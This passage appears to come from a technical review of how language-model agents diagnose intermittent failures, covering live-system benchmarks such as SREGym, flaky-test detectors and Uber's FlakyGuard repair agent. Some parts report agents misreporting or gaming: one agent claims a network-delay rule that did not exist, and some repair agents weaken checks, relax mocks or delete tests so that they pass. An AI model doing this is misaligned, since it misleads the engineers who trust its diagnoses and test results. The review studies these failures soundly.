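The three models declined to name a cause in only 16 of the 375 cases. The cause had been removed from the summaries and the models could not investigate, so many of the summaries probably fit several explanations equally well. A calibrated model would have abstained or expressed doubt far more often.

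### What a recording leaves out

In a live system with an intermittent fault, the same request can fail now and succeed a minute later, and an investigator can learn from the difference. A static snapshot, such as those in the benchmark Cloud-OpsBench, returns the same answer to the same query every time. Clark and colleagues, who built the live test environment SREGym, object to such snapshots, arguing that they remove the nondeterminism and, with it, the work of forming a hypothesis, probing the system and watching how it responds.

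When failures are intermittent, the agent loses a lot by being unable to repeat a request 300 times to estimate how often it fails, wait for the next burst, or change one condition and see whether the failures stop.

An agent working from a recording is also told when to look. OpenRCA gives every agent the half-hour window that contains the failure, and the methods of Wang and colleagues and of Gopal and Krishnan also receive the number of faults to find. An engineer at the online shop investigating a few checkout timeouts a day knows neither the window nor the number of faults.

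Recordings give every agent the same evidence, so no agent scores higher because the fault happened to be easier to diagnose during its run. They also match the conditions of some real investigations, since engineers sometimes have only a recording to work from after a restart has wiped out the live state.

### Ninety failures in live systems

SREGym runs applications on Kubernetes, a system that starts software on a group of machines and restarts it if it crashes. Simulated customers book hotels, buy train tickets or use a social network, and experimenters plant a fault. The agent can query metrics, logs and traces, and run commands that inspect or change the system. It submits a written diagnosis, then attempts a repair without learning whether the diagnosis was right.

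In spring 2026, Clark and colleagues tested three agents on 90 problems: Stratus, which was built for operations work, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. They took 34 of the problems from earlier benchmarks, wrote 43 more with similar faults, and added 13 with new kinds of faults, including hardware faults and faults that interact. They ran each problem three times, which gives 270 diagnoses per agent in each condition.

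Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied the nine-question checklist and agreed with a human expert 95% of the time. Two judges can agree by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which counts only agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement was about one half, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.90.

Other judges matched the expert less closely. GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert on 85% of the diagnoses and Kimi K2.5 on 88%, although the two models agreed with each other on 97%. Two models can evidently make the same mistakes, so a judge's accuracy has to be measured against a person. A different judge could also have changed the success rates by several percentage points.

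The table gives the share of diagnoses that passed, with and without brief, unrelated disturbances in the system.

| Agent and model | All 90 problems, undisturbed | All 90 problems, disturbed | 13 new problems, undisturbed | 13 new problems, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 38.5% | 51.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 25.6% | 28.2% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 33.3% | 20.5% |
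| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 15.4% | 17.9% |

### Disturbances that come and go

The disturbances included a component crashing and restarting, a few lost requests, and another program using up a machine's processor. SREGym introduced two at random every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes. Most of the planted faults, such as a wrong network port, stayed in place throughout. The comparison therefore shows what happens when irrelevant evidence comes and goes, not when the fault itself does.

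The success rate fell for all four pairs of agent and model, and for three of them it fell by about ten points. If the runs were independent, a ten-point gap between two sets of 270 would arise by chance a little over 1% of the time. Three runs of the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the evidence is weaker than that. Still, it would be odd for three of the four rates to fall by about the same amount by chance.

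We would expect this drop from chance coincidences. The disturbed runs nearly always contained an anomaly somewhere, just as a busy company nearly always has a recent change, and the agents tended to accept the first plausible anomaly they found as the cause.

Results on the 13 new problems give no sound reason to think that disturbances help. Over three runs of each problem, Claude Code got 20 of 39 diagnoses right with the disturbances and 15 of 39 without them. A gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time if the disturbances had no effect and the runs were independent. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 35, and allowing for repeated runs of the same problem would widen it. Codex and Stratus with Kimi K2.5 each gained one correct diagnosis with the disturbances, while Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 lost five.

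The sample is large enough to show that the new problems are harder. Without disturbances, Claude Code correctly diagnosed 78% of the other 77 problems, twice its rate on the new ones.

### A disk that sometimes fails to read

One of the new problems involves a fault that is itself intermittent. SREGym makes some attempts to read files on one machine return an error, as a disk with damaged sectors would. The failure then spreads upwards:

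1. MongoDB, a database on that machine, cannot read the files that describe its own storage. It crashes and logs "read: input/output error".
2. A cache that fetches data from the database starts to report errors too.
3. Requests that depend on the cache or the database fail.

Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each tried the problem three times, without any added disturbances. They noticed the errors around the cache and attributed them to software. Some diagnoses said that the cache had dropped its connections. Others said that customers' requests had overwhelmed it, or that the application handled read errors badly. None suggested that the hardware might be defective.

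None of the nine runs came close to a correct diagnosis. The highest score was 0.22, or two points out of nine, and every run scored zero on the questions about mechanism. Nine runs are too few to rule out that these agents could sometimes solve the problem. If each run had a 28% chance of success, all nine would fail about 5% of the time.

The agents may not have been able to examine the disk directly. An engineer would normally run dmesg on the affected machine to read the operating system's messages, and smartctl to read the drive's own health record. SREGym's agents had telemetry and kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool. On many installations kubectl can open a session on the underlying machine, but Clark and colleagues do not say whether theirs allowed it. It is also unclear what the two commands would have shown. One way SREGym simulates such faults is by intercepting a program's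 read requests, which would leave the drive's health record clean.

Even if the agents couldn't test the disk themselves, they had reason to suspect it, because an input/output error on a file read usually points to storage and dropped network connections would not explain the error. An agent can use kubectl to list which machine each program runs on, so it could have checked whether the crashing databases shared one. It could also have named the disk as a possible cause and asked a person to check it. No agent proposed a disk-level check in any run.

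The experiment can't show how much of the difficulty came from intermittency. Clark and colleagues attribute the failure to the agents' poor understanding of how hardware affects the software running on it. If they are right, the agents might also have misdiagnosed a disk that failed on every read.

### Two faults that keep an overload going

The metastable problems, in which an overload outlasts its trigger, are hard for a different reason. Each combines two faults: a bad application setting, such as a retry policy that multiplies traffic, and a limit on processor time or memory that leaves the system too little spare capacity to recover. The limit produces no errors or failed requests of its own, so an agent finds it only by reading the configuration.

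The agents reliably found the application setting but almost never found the limit. In one run Codex found the limit but dismissed the application setting as a side effect. No run identified how the two interacted. The full repair is to remove the limit and restart the application, though agents sometimes restored the service by correcting the setting and restarting.

In another run the agent missed both faults. The bad setting made every program in the application pause very often to reclaim unused memory. The agent saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between one program sending a request and another answering it, while the second program's own work took microseconds. It concluded that the delay must be in the network. It reported that a tool called netem was adding about 150 milliseconds in each direction on one program's connection, but no such rule existed.

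The 150 is just half of 300, though it looks like a measurement. Engineers use netem mainly to imitate slow networks in tests, so the agent may have been guessing how an experimenter had set up the problem. A pause to reclaim memory and a slow network can both cause that kind of gap between two programs. The agent never looked at the memory setting, which would slow every program. The supposed network rule would slow only one, so timing a few other programs could have distinguished the two explanations.

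### How long the agents look

In SREGym, Claude Code took about five minutes on average to submit a diagnosis, Codex took three to four, and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 took two to three. That is enough time when the fault is always present. But if the shop's checkout times out five times a day at random moments, a five-minute investigation has less than a 2% chance of coinciding with a timeout. The agent would have to wait for the next timeout or rely on stored telemetry.

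These agents spent few of their tool calls waiting or checking stored metrics and traces. Deliberate pauses made up roughly 3 to 6% of calls. Between 60 and 72% were read-only kubectl commands, mostly ones that list the system's current state or fetch a program's logs. Claude Code and Codex used monitoring tools that store metrics and traces in only 2 to 3% of calls, while Stratus, which has purpose-built tools for this, did so in 15 to 17%. The current state will show a wrong port, but it may look healthy an hour after a burst of timeouts.

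None of the benchmarks described here tests agents on both constant and intermittent versions of the same fault, so none directly measures how much accuracy an agent loses when a fault comes and goes. SREGym already switches its disturbances on and off on a schedule and could presumably do the same with its faults.

### A stream of overlapping faults

In production, problems also overlap, and nobody announces when one begins. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under those conditions in September 2026. Each run introduces about sixty faults within an hour, and each lasts four to twelve minutes before the experimenters remove it. On average, about six faults are active at once. Every two minutes, the agent reads the accumulated alerts and has 110 seconds to act.

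For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for linking an alert to it, another third for then naming the responsible component and the defective part, and the last third for repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100 and located 49.1% of the faults. It used fixed rules to group the alerts and the model Kimi K2.5 to diagnose them. Codex and Claude Code located between 4% and 14%, depending on the model. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. A simple script with no language model located 36.4%, more than all but two of the eighteen combinations of method and model.

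These numbers probably understate what agents can do. Tian and colleagues chose two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and say that neither was the most capable available. Their scoring also requires an exact match with a name on an accepted list, so a correct diagnosis worded differently gets no credit. Scores varied a lot with the schedule of faults. On one application, the same agent scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on three schedules.

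A side experiment allows a rough comparison between lasting and temporary faults. In shorter runs where every fault lasted until the end, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 located 6 of 30 faults (20%) with five faults per run and 17 of 60 (28%) with ten. In full-length runs, where faults came and went, it located only about 8%. The full-length runs also had many more faults at once and differed in other ways, so the number of simultaneous faults may explain the drop better than their short duration.

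Overlapping faults made many alerts ambiguous, with 39% to 76% fitting more than one active fault, depending on the application. As the full-length runs grew busier, the same agent went from filing about 4 incident reports each time it woke to about 36, while the number of times it consulted the system rose only from 9 to 14.

Faults that disappear by themselves also make a useless repair look successful. Tian and colleagues therefore credit a repair only if the agent made it before the fault was scheduled to be removed and the symptom then stayed away.

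### Results from newer models

The SREGym scores are for models from spring 2026, so they are a poor estimate of the best that agents can do now. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Clark and colleagues note that two commercial products released in October 2026, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0, came with their own SREGym results.

Other 2026 tests suggest that the choice of benchmark affects scores at least as much as the choice of model. On ITBench-AA, a set of incident snapshots, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 46%. Longer investigations did not always score higher, partly because the benchmark penalises agents for naming components besides the true cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns.

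Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* has 1,079 tasks and gives agents telemetry and source code from an application with 19 services. The best of five frontier models found the root cause 25% of the time, and models gave an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. Traversal sells a diagnostic agent and built the test with researchers at Cornell Tech and Columbia, so it has a commercial interest in showing that general models struggle. The low score may reflect harder tasks or stricter marking as much as weaker models.

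Some of Traversal's tasks are controls, where the right answer is that there is no incident. These tasks discourage an agent from inventing a cause. But an intermittent failure can be mistaken for a control, because the shop's order service would look much the same between bursts of errors. An agent that looked only at the current state could report with high confidence that nothing was wrong, even though checkouts would time out again a few hours later.

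## How well do language models diagnose flaky tests?

Language models can repair many flaky tests, but it is less clear how often they correctly diagnose the cause. In most experiments, models given only a test's code could barely distinguish flaky tests from reliable ones. An agent at Uber that also had records of failing runs produced working repairs for almost half of the flaky tests it could reproduce. A working repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right, and few studies check the diagnosis.

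Researchers have studied flaky tests more than other intermittent failures because they can rerun the tests at will and check whether a fix works. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, Sumon and Erfan, 2026) provides more than 1,100 flaky tests, each with scripts that reproduce the failure, apply a fix and check that the test is no longer flaky.

### Detecting, explaining and repairing

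Suppose one of the shop's tests places an order and immediately looks for a confirmation email, which a separate thread sends a moment later. Someone studying this test could be doing any of three tasks:

- **Detection** means recognising that the test is flaky. A few reruns might be enough.
- **Diagnosis** means explaining that the test doesn't wait for the email.
- **Repair** means making the test pass reliably. Waiting for the email would work, but so would deleting the check.

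Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. Deleting the check, for instance, requires no understanding of the cause.

*Predicting Flaky Tests Categories using Few-Shot Learning* (2022) presents FlakyCat, a tool that takes tests already known to be flaky and sorts them by category of cause. On 343 tests, the easiest categories to identify were time, asynchronous waits and unordered collections (data structures that may return their items in a different order each time), while concurrency was harder. Even a correct category is only a partial diagnosis, since the label "concurrency" doesn't identify which threads interfere or where. According to *NeuroFlake* (2026), models of this kind also tend to memorise surface cues, such as a variable named "sleep", without learning the logic of the defect.

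### How detectors earned their high scores

Several published detectors read a test's code and predict whether it is flaky without running it. Some reported F1 scores above 0.9. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged tests that really are flaky, with recall, the share of flaky tests that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In July 2026, Gültekin and colleagues reproduced three of these detectors and found that much of their success came from the way researchers had tested them. All three use CodeBERT, a small language model from 2020, further trained on labelled tests.

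One problem is that IDoFT, a public collection of flaky tests, contains no reliable tests to compare them with. Earlier researchers labelled repaired versions of the flaky tests "non-flaky", so each of these examples was nearly identical to a flaky one except for the repair. In one project, almost every repaired test contained the same extra line, which reset a counter. Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, found that a rule looking only for that line would score 0.96 on the project, though it would be useless anywhere else.

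Two of the detectors, Flakify and FlakyQ, also had a data leak. Researchers commonly divide the tests into ten parts, train a model on nine, evaluate it on the tenth, and repeat this once for each part. The model should be reset before each round, but in these detectors it wasn't, so from the second round onwards it had already trained on tests whose labels it was supposed to predict.

Randomly splitting the data puts tests from the same project in both the training and the test sets. A model can then score well by learning patterns specific to that project, such as a helper function that its flaky tests share, without recognising flakiness in general.

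The table shows how Flakify's scores changed as Gültekin and colleagues removed these advantages. The IDoFT column gives the average of the F1 scores for flaky and non-flaky tests, weighted by the number of each. The other column gives the F1 score for flaky tests alone, on the FlakeFlagger tests that Alshammari and colleagues had rerun 10,000 times.

| Evaluation | IDoFT | FlakeFlagger |
|---|---|---|
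| With the data leak | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Without the leak | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Without the leak, on unseen projects | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Calling every test flaky, on unseen projects | 0.80 | 0.14 |

On unseen projects, Flakify did no better than a program that labels every test flaky. That program scores well on IDoFT only because most tests in that dataset are flaky.

The third detector, FlakyXBert, learns from labelled examples in the same project it is tested on, so the researchers couldn't try it on unseen projects. Its published results included four projects whose saved output came from a different project's run. Correcting these errors lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.83.

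### C-IDoFT: the same flaky tests with better labels

These results might understate the detectors' ability, because telling a flaky test from its own repaired version in an unfamiliar project may be harder than telling it from an ordinary reliable test. So Gültekin and colleagues built a second dataset, C-IDoFT, with different non-flaky examples. They kept 1,319 of IDoFT's flaky tests, all confirmed by developers, from 57 projects. Then they ran the parts of the projects containing those tests 500 times and treated the 53,149 tests whose results never changed as non-flaky.

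Two CodeBERT detectors, trained on some of the projects and tested on the others, found only 2% and 12% of the flaky tests, with F1 scores of 0.035 and 0.070. Only 2.4% of the tests were flaky, so a program that flagged every test would have a precision of 0.024, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.05. One detector scored below that level, and the other exceeded it by less than the variation between rounds. A program that called every test reliable would have been right 97.6% of the time, so accuracy alone would not have shown how poorly the detectors performed.

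When the researchers split the same data at random, the F1 scores rose to 0.75 and 0.69. C-IDoFT has no repaired near-copies, so the detectors were probably relying on features shared by tests in the same project. A random split can evidently inflate scores even when the labels are sound.

Five hundred runs will miss some rare failures, so a few of the tests labeled "non-flaky" are probably flaky. A detector's correct warnings about those tests could be counted as false alarms, but the mislabeling can't explain why the detectors missed nearly all the confirmed flaky tests.

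### FlakeBench: when the cause shows in the code

On another benchmark, FlakeBench, the same two detectors found 261 of the 263 flaky tests in unseen projects, with few false alarms.

Gültekin and colleagues suggest that FlakeBench's flaky tests are unusually easy to recognise. They come from FlakyCat's collection, where a test was assigned to a category only if someone could recognise the cause from the developer's fix and its accompanying message. FlakeBench keeps five of the categories, including unordered collections and asynchronous waits, and drops others, such as network problems and randomness. A test that expects items from an unordered collection in a fixed order has a visible flaw, but a test that depends on a slow server may look correct.

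Alternatively, the detectors may have learned to recognise where a test came from. FlakeBench's flaky tests came from developers' repairs, while its non-flaky ones passed 100 reruns and did not share a test class with any known flaky test, so the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to flakiness. If the detectors relied on those differences, that would help explain why much larger models that had not trained on FlakeBench did badly on it.

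### Larger models and human readers

Berndt and colleagues gave three of these larger models, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-Coder-480b, only a test's code and asked whether the test was flaky. They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and averages 0 for random guesses. The best result on IDoFT was 0.27, from GPT-OSS with six worked examples in its prompt. The best result on FlakeBench was 0.17, from a model that flagged about half of the flaky tests, but only about one in ten of the tests it flagged was flaky.

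The answers also changed from run to run, even with settings meant to make them repeatable. With one prompt, GPT-4o changed its answer on about a quarter of FlakeBench's tests between runs, although its overall scores barely moved.

All three models are well behind those of late 2026, and a newer one might do better, but no model can find information that the code doesn't contain. To see how often the code is enough, two of the researchers read 50 flaky tests from IDoFT and rated how likely a skilled Java developer would be to recognise each as flaky. Their ratings depended heavily on the test. Of the 100 ratings, 24 were "very unlikely", the lowest of five options, and only eight were the middle option.

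In one test that the reviewers thought a developer would catch, the program converted an object to text and compared it with a fixed string, although the fields could appear in any order. In one they thought a developer would miss, a function changed a shared counter, and neither the function's code nor the change appeared in the test. The reviewers were judging whether the evidence was visible. They knew all 50 tests were flaky and could look up a fix if the problem wasn't obvious, so a developer without those advantages might catch even fewer of them.

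### FlakeCI: adding the log

A log records some of what happened when a test failed, so it should help with diagnosis. Gültekin and colleagues studied this with end-to-end tests, which operate a whole application as a user would, usually through a web browser. They searched more than 450,000 automated runs of open-source projects for tests that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code under the same job. The resulting dataset, FlakeCI, has 86 flaky tests. One researcher read the code and logs and could name a cause for 36 of them, the 42% mentioned earlier.

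Of those 36, 23 involved a network or an outside service, 7 involved the environment or its settings, 5 involved leftover state and 1 involved an asynchronous wait. In one case, a test of Bratislava's city website failed because the live site was temporarily unavailable. In another, the application had built a network address with "undefined" in place of the port number. Neither problem appeared in the test code.

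The 42% is what one careful person could find, and the researchers treat it as a lower bound. A model might recognise causes that the person missed.

The code and log are often not enough to determine the cause, so Gültekin and colleagues propose replacing the label "flaky" with a calibrated probability that a test will fail in a given environment. They also suggest having agents change that environment, for example by slowing the network, to see which changes affect the result.

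### FlakyGuard at Uber

FlakyGuard, an agent for repairing flaky tests, gathers much more evidence. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang et al., 2025) describes the agent's first six months at Uber, on a codebase of more than 100 million lines of Go. In the paper's experiments, the agent used OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

One of their examples resembles the shop's missing email. A test calls a function that starts a background task, which is supposed to update a record. The test uses a mock of the component that does the updating and expects it to be called once. If the test ends before the background task has run, the mock reports that the call never happened. The function that starts the task is several calls and files away from the test, and the error message doesn't mention it.

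FlakyGuard handles such a test in four steps:

1. It runs the test 1,000 times to reproduce the failure. If nothing fails, it runs the test together with its neighbours another 1,000 times, and gives up if that doesn't work either.
2. It records which functions called which during a failing run. This leaves out code that the test never reached.
3. The language model starts from the test and follows only the calls that look relevant to the error. In the example it picked 27 of 264 functions, then narrowed them to five.
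4. The model proposes a cause and a plan, then writes a repair. The repair must compile and pass as many reruns as the agent used to reproduce the failure.

If a repair fails, FlakyGuard tries again. It can gather evidence three times, propose two explanations each time and write three repairs for each explanation, which gives it up to 18 attempts per test.

The agent attempted 1,115 flaky tests and reproduced 798. It produced passing repairs for 380, or 47.6% of those reproduced. Developers accepted 197 repairs, which is 52% of the repairs and 18% of the initial tests.

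In a separate comparison on 295 reproducible tests, choosing the right evidence raised o1's repair rate from 45% with only the test code to 66% with the functions FlakyGuard selected. These figures count any repair that passed the reruns, whether or not a developer would have accepted it.

### Does a successful repair mean the diagnosis was right?

A repair can pass 1,000 reruns without addressing the cause of the flakiness, as the background-task example shows. When the model saw only the test code, it changed the mock so that the test would pass even if the mock was never called. This stopped the flaky failures, but the test could no longer detect a real bug that skipped the update. FlakyGuard's repair, which would also pass the reruns, addressed the cause by making the test wait for the background task.

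Trying many repairs also makes it more likely that a useless one will pass by chance. If a test fails in 0.3% of runs and the runs are independent, a useless repair has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 times in a row. If an agent tries 18 useless repairs, the chance that at least one passes all 1,000 runs is about 60%. For a test that fails in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one of the 18 passes is below 0.1%. The number of attempts matters most for rare failures, and an agent that reports only its successful attempt makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

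FlakyGuard's instructions allow it to change only the test, so if the fault is in the software under test, it can at best stop the test from failing. One accepted repair lengthened a timer so that two events were less likely to become ready at the same moment. FlakyGuard's explanation of the failure may well have been correct, but the failure could still return on a slow enough machine.

Developers' approval adds some evidence, because they know the code and may notice a repair that weakens a test. They told Li and colleagues that they didn't want mocks relaxed in the way described above. But people also accept repairs that miss the cause, as they did with the lengthened waits at Microsoft. All 19 developers who answered a survey said FlakyGuard's explanations were useful, but that doesn't show the explanations were true. When the researchers compared the two models, they found 19 tests on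 which both had the same evidence but only one produced a working repair. In seven of these, the unsuccessful model had named the wrong cause, and its explanation still looked plausible.

A rejected repair doesn't show that the diagnosis was wrong. Some of Uber's developers turned down repairs because they were too long, ignored the team's own helper functions or arrived when someone was already fixing the test. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) found a larger gap between accuracy and acceptance at Google, where an agent called FlowAgent repairs ordinary test failures. Three expert developers judged its fixes accurate for 67% of the failures they reviewed, but developers applied only about 10% of its suggestions (28,554 of 295,508). Some of the unhelpful suggestions commented out the failing test. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes similar behaviour in an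 agent for testing user interfaces, which sometimes weakened checks or deleted tests to get a passing result.

Uber's 52% acceptance rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often FlakyGuard's diagnoses were right. Calibrating the agent's confidence in a cause against acceptance alone would be a mistake, because the agent could learn to predict which repairs developers accept.

### From single tests to whole build jobs

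A test is often one step in an automated job that also downloads software, compiles code or deploys a new version. Any of these steps can fail intermittently. At TELUS, a quarter of the failed jobs in 80 projects were flaky. *On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures* sorted 4,511 of these failures into 46 categories by searching their logs for known error messages. The table lists the five most common categories, with flaky tests for comparison.

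| Category | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect environment variable (a setting stored outside the code) | 14.9% |
| No connection to Docker, the program that runs packaged software | 7.2% |
| Failed login to the platform that hosts the packages | 7.0% |
| Job exceeded its time limit | 6.8% |
| Software package ("image") not found | 4.9% |
| Flaky test | 4.0% |

The mix of causes was very different in open-source Java projects. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* attributed 65% of flaky failures to flaky tests, 15.8% to the network and 6.3% to trouble obtaining other software the project needed. An agent's starting probabilities therefore depend on where it works. Suppose a log contains a message that is four times as likely when a flaky test caused the failure as when something else did. An agent that starts from 65% should raise its probability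 of a flaky test to 88%, while one that starts from TELUS's 4% should raise it only to 14%.

The likely cause of flakiness can also depend on who wrote the tests. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* examined database tests written by two language models and found that 72 of 115 flaky tests relied on an order that the software didn't guarantee. An agent investigating such tests should give that cause much more weight than it would for the browser tests in FlakeCI.

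Starting probabilities also go out of date. Docker connection failures were the second most common category over TELUS's six years of records, but none occurred after February 2022, more than two years before the data ended. Failures in deploying one type of network gateway appeared only after a major change to the company's systems. An agent that used the six-year averages would keep suspecting Docker connection failures after they had stopped and would underestimate the likelihood of gateway failures.

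Failures in the most common category may not be intermittent in the usual sense, because developers can correct an environment variable without changing the code. A job that fails and then passes after such a correction will count as flaky. Some of the GitHub failures were similar, such as jobs that failed until somebody added a required label. An agent should check whether anyone changed a setting between the two runs before treating a failure like this as random.

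Both studies sorted failures largely by their error messages, so the categories are also closer to symptoms than to root causes. An agent that reports "compilation error" as the cause is only repeating the message. When the GitHub researchers looked more closely at 25 intermittent compilation errors, they traced seven to the network and six to corrupted stored files.

Other failures may fit none of the known categories. TELUS's search rules could not label 14% of the flaky failures that had logs, and the published percentages exclude them. An agent that must choose one of the 46 categories would be overconfident because it would give no probability to any other cause.

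A build can also fail for a reason other than flakiness or the latest change. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (Huang, da Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined 77,354 failed builds in seven Apache projects. In 10,316 of them, about 13%, developers' comments contained words such as "unrelated", which suggested that the latest change wasn't to blame. The paper distinguishes these failures from flaky ones because they can recur on every run, for example when someone else's earlier change broke the build. An agent that rules out the latest change should therefore consider a lasting fault elsewhere before it calls the failure flaky.

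## Why do agents settle on the wrong cause?

Agents often go wrong by accepting an early explanation without testing it properly. In cases researchers have traced, some agents never looked at the faulty component, while others kept their theory despite seeing evidence against it. In the conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes language models as superhuman at observing logs and traces but still poor at telling causation from correlation when they look for a root cause. This is one engineer's judgement, but Anthropic sells such models and would gain more from a favourable assessment.

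### Stopping at the first plausible anomaly

In one SREGym problem, the frontend of an online shop lacks an environment variable that it needs to send requests. Clark and colleagues gave the problem to Stratus and Claude Code, and neither agent inspected the frontend in any run. Stratus noticed that another program had a low memory limit, blamed that, and raised the limit, which could not supply the missing variable. Claude Code blamed the infrastructure that collects request traces.

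Clark and colleagues call this approach greedy because the agent stops looking at the first plausible abnormality. Some of the abnormalities were temporary disturbances the experimenters had added. Others, including low memory limits, were ordinary features of the application. If a limit was just as low while the shop was working, the agent would have found it whatever caused the failure. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the low limit provides almost no evidence about the cause. A record of Kubernetes stopping the program for exceeding its memory limit would have been much better evidence.

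Large systems contain many harmless oddities, so a greedy agent's answer depends heavily on where it looks first. People make the same mistake. For example, Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack because their status page had failed.

### Explaining away contrary evidence

Another SREGym problem sets an invalid password on Valkey, a database, while the application is running. A program that depends on the database can't log in, so it crashes. The agents often blamed a memory shortage, again pointing to low limits. But they had also seen a start-up check open a network connection to the database while the program's own attempt to use the database failed, which suggests that the database was running but refusing the login. In one run, the agent mentioned the password-setting command several times as a possible cause and still reported a memory problem.

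An example with invented numbers shows how much the observation should have changed the agent's confidence. Suppose the agent initially assigns a 60% probability to a memory fault, 20% to a password fault and 20% to all other causes. Suppose a successful connection followed by a failed login would occur in 90% of password faults, 10% of memory faults and 20% of other cases. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of a password fault to 64% and lowers that of a memory fault to 21%. An agent that still reports 60% confidence in a memory fault has ignored the observation.

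Clark and colleagues found that once an agent had written down a candidate cause, it tended to interpret later evidence as support for that cause. In several runs with added disturbances, agents found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating. A longer investigation would not have helped these agents unless they also revised their diagnoses more readily.

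### Which reasoning failures go with wrong answers

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) measured how often reasoning errors accompany a wrong diagnosis. They ran 48,000 simulated scenarios based on 300 recorded faults in two test applications. Six open-weight models each received a list of alerts and a description of how the system's parts were connected, then proposed three ranked causes. The models didn't have to search raw telemetry, so their mistakes mostly reflect their reasoning. Even so, the best results included the right component and fault type among the three proposals in 36% of cases on one application and 9% on the other.

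The researchers developed a taxonomy of 16 reasoning failures from 170 of the models' outputs.

| Kind | Reasoning failures |
|---|---|
| General | Inventing evidence; getting events in the wrong order; claiming unsupported causal links; relying on weak evidence; anchoring on one hypothesis; using invalid logic; contradicting itself |
| Specific to root cause analysis | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that shows the symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
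| Procedural | Failing to update beliefs; treating imagined tool results as real; speculating at length; repeating steps without progress; making arithmetic errors |

GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the models' records for these failures. Four predicted wrong answers most clearly: anchoring, repetition without progress, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update beliefs. When any of them was present, accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. For example, if 40% of diagnoses without anchoring were right, at most 22% of those with it would be. Stratus's fixation on a memory limit looks like anchoring, and the password case looks like a failure to update beliefs.

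These are associations, and a difficult fault could cause both the anchoring and the wrong answer, so stopping a model from anchoring might improve its accuracy by less than the gap. Two failures, relying on weak evidence and blaming the component that shows the symptom, were associated with more correct answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement for three proposals. A model with one good explanation had to add two weaker ones, and a flaw in any of the three counted against the whole record.

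Extra data could also mislead the models. They were often more accurate without the alerts from request traces. With those alerts, they focused on which service had called which and neglected other connections, such as which machine a program was running on. An agent that does this would struggle to diagnose SREGym's faulty disk, where the failing programs are connected by the machine they run on. But all six models are far behind those of late 2026, and newer models may make these errors less often.

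### Misread data and the limits of better prompts

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (February 2026), Kim, Park and colleagues looked for errors at each stage of an agent's investigation. They ran five models on all 335 OpenRCA failures, 1,675 runs in all. In the OpenRCA agent, a controller decides what to examine, and an executor writes and runs the code, then sends back a summary in ordinary language. The researchers identified 12 pitfalls, which arose within the reasoning of the controller or the executor, between the two, or between the agent and the computer it was using. The table shows some of the main ones.

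| Where it arose | Pitfall | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Misinterpreted what the data meant | 71.2% of runs |
| Reasoning | Skipped a relevant component or metric | 63.9% of runs |
| Reasoning | Mistook a symptom for the cause | 39.9% of runs |
| Reasoning | Did not check a finding against another source | 18.6% of runs |
| Between the parts | Code did not do what the controller had asked | 18.8% of steps |
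| Computing environment | Ran out of steps | 4.1% of runs |

The models got every part of the answer right in only 3.9% to 12.5% of cases. The pitfall rates show which pitfalls were common in these runs, but not which ones determined whether a diagnosis was right.

Kim and colleagues tried to improve Claude Sonnet 4's diagnoses with two new prompts, but neither helped meaningfully on 70 failures from the Bank system. One prompt required an explicit hypothesis for each category of metric. The agent then examined metrics it had previously ignored, but it misinterpreted the data about as often as before. The other prompt described the common pitfalls. The agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes.

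Changing the information passed between the controller and the executor worked better. When the executor also returned its code and full output, and the controller included its reasoning, communication errors fell by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4. The effect on diagnosis is too small to be sure of, with fully correct answers rising from 0 to 2 out of 41 for GPT-5 mini and from 1 to 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

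Kim and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the shared agent design, because all five models misread data and skipped evidence at similar rates. But the models also faced the same difficult data and may have had similar weaknesses, and either could explain the similar rates.

### Was the evidence there?

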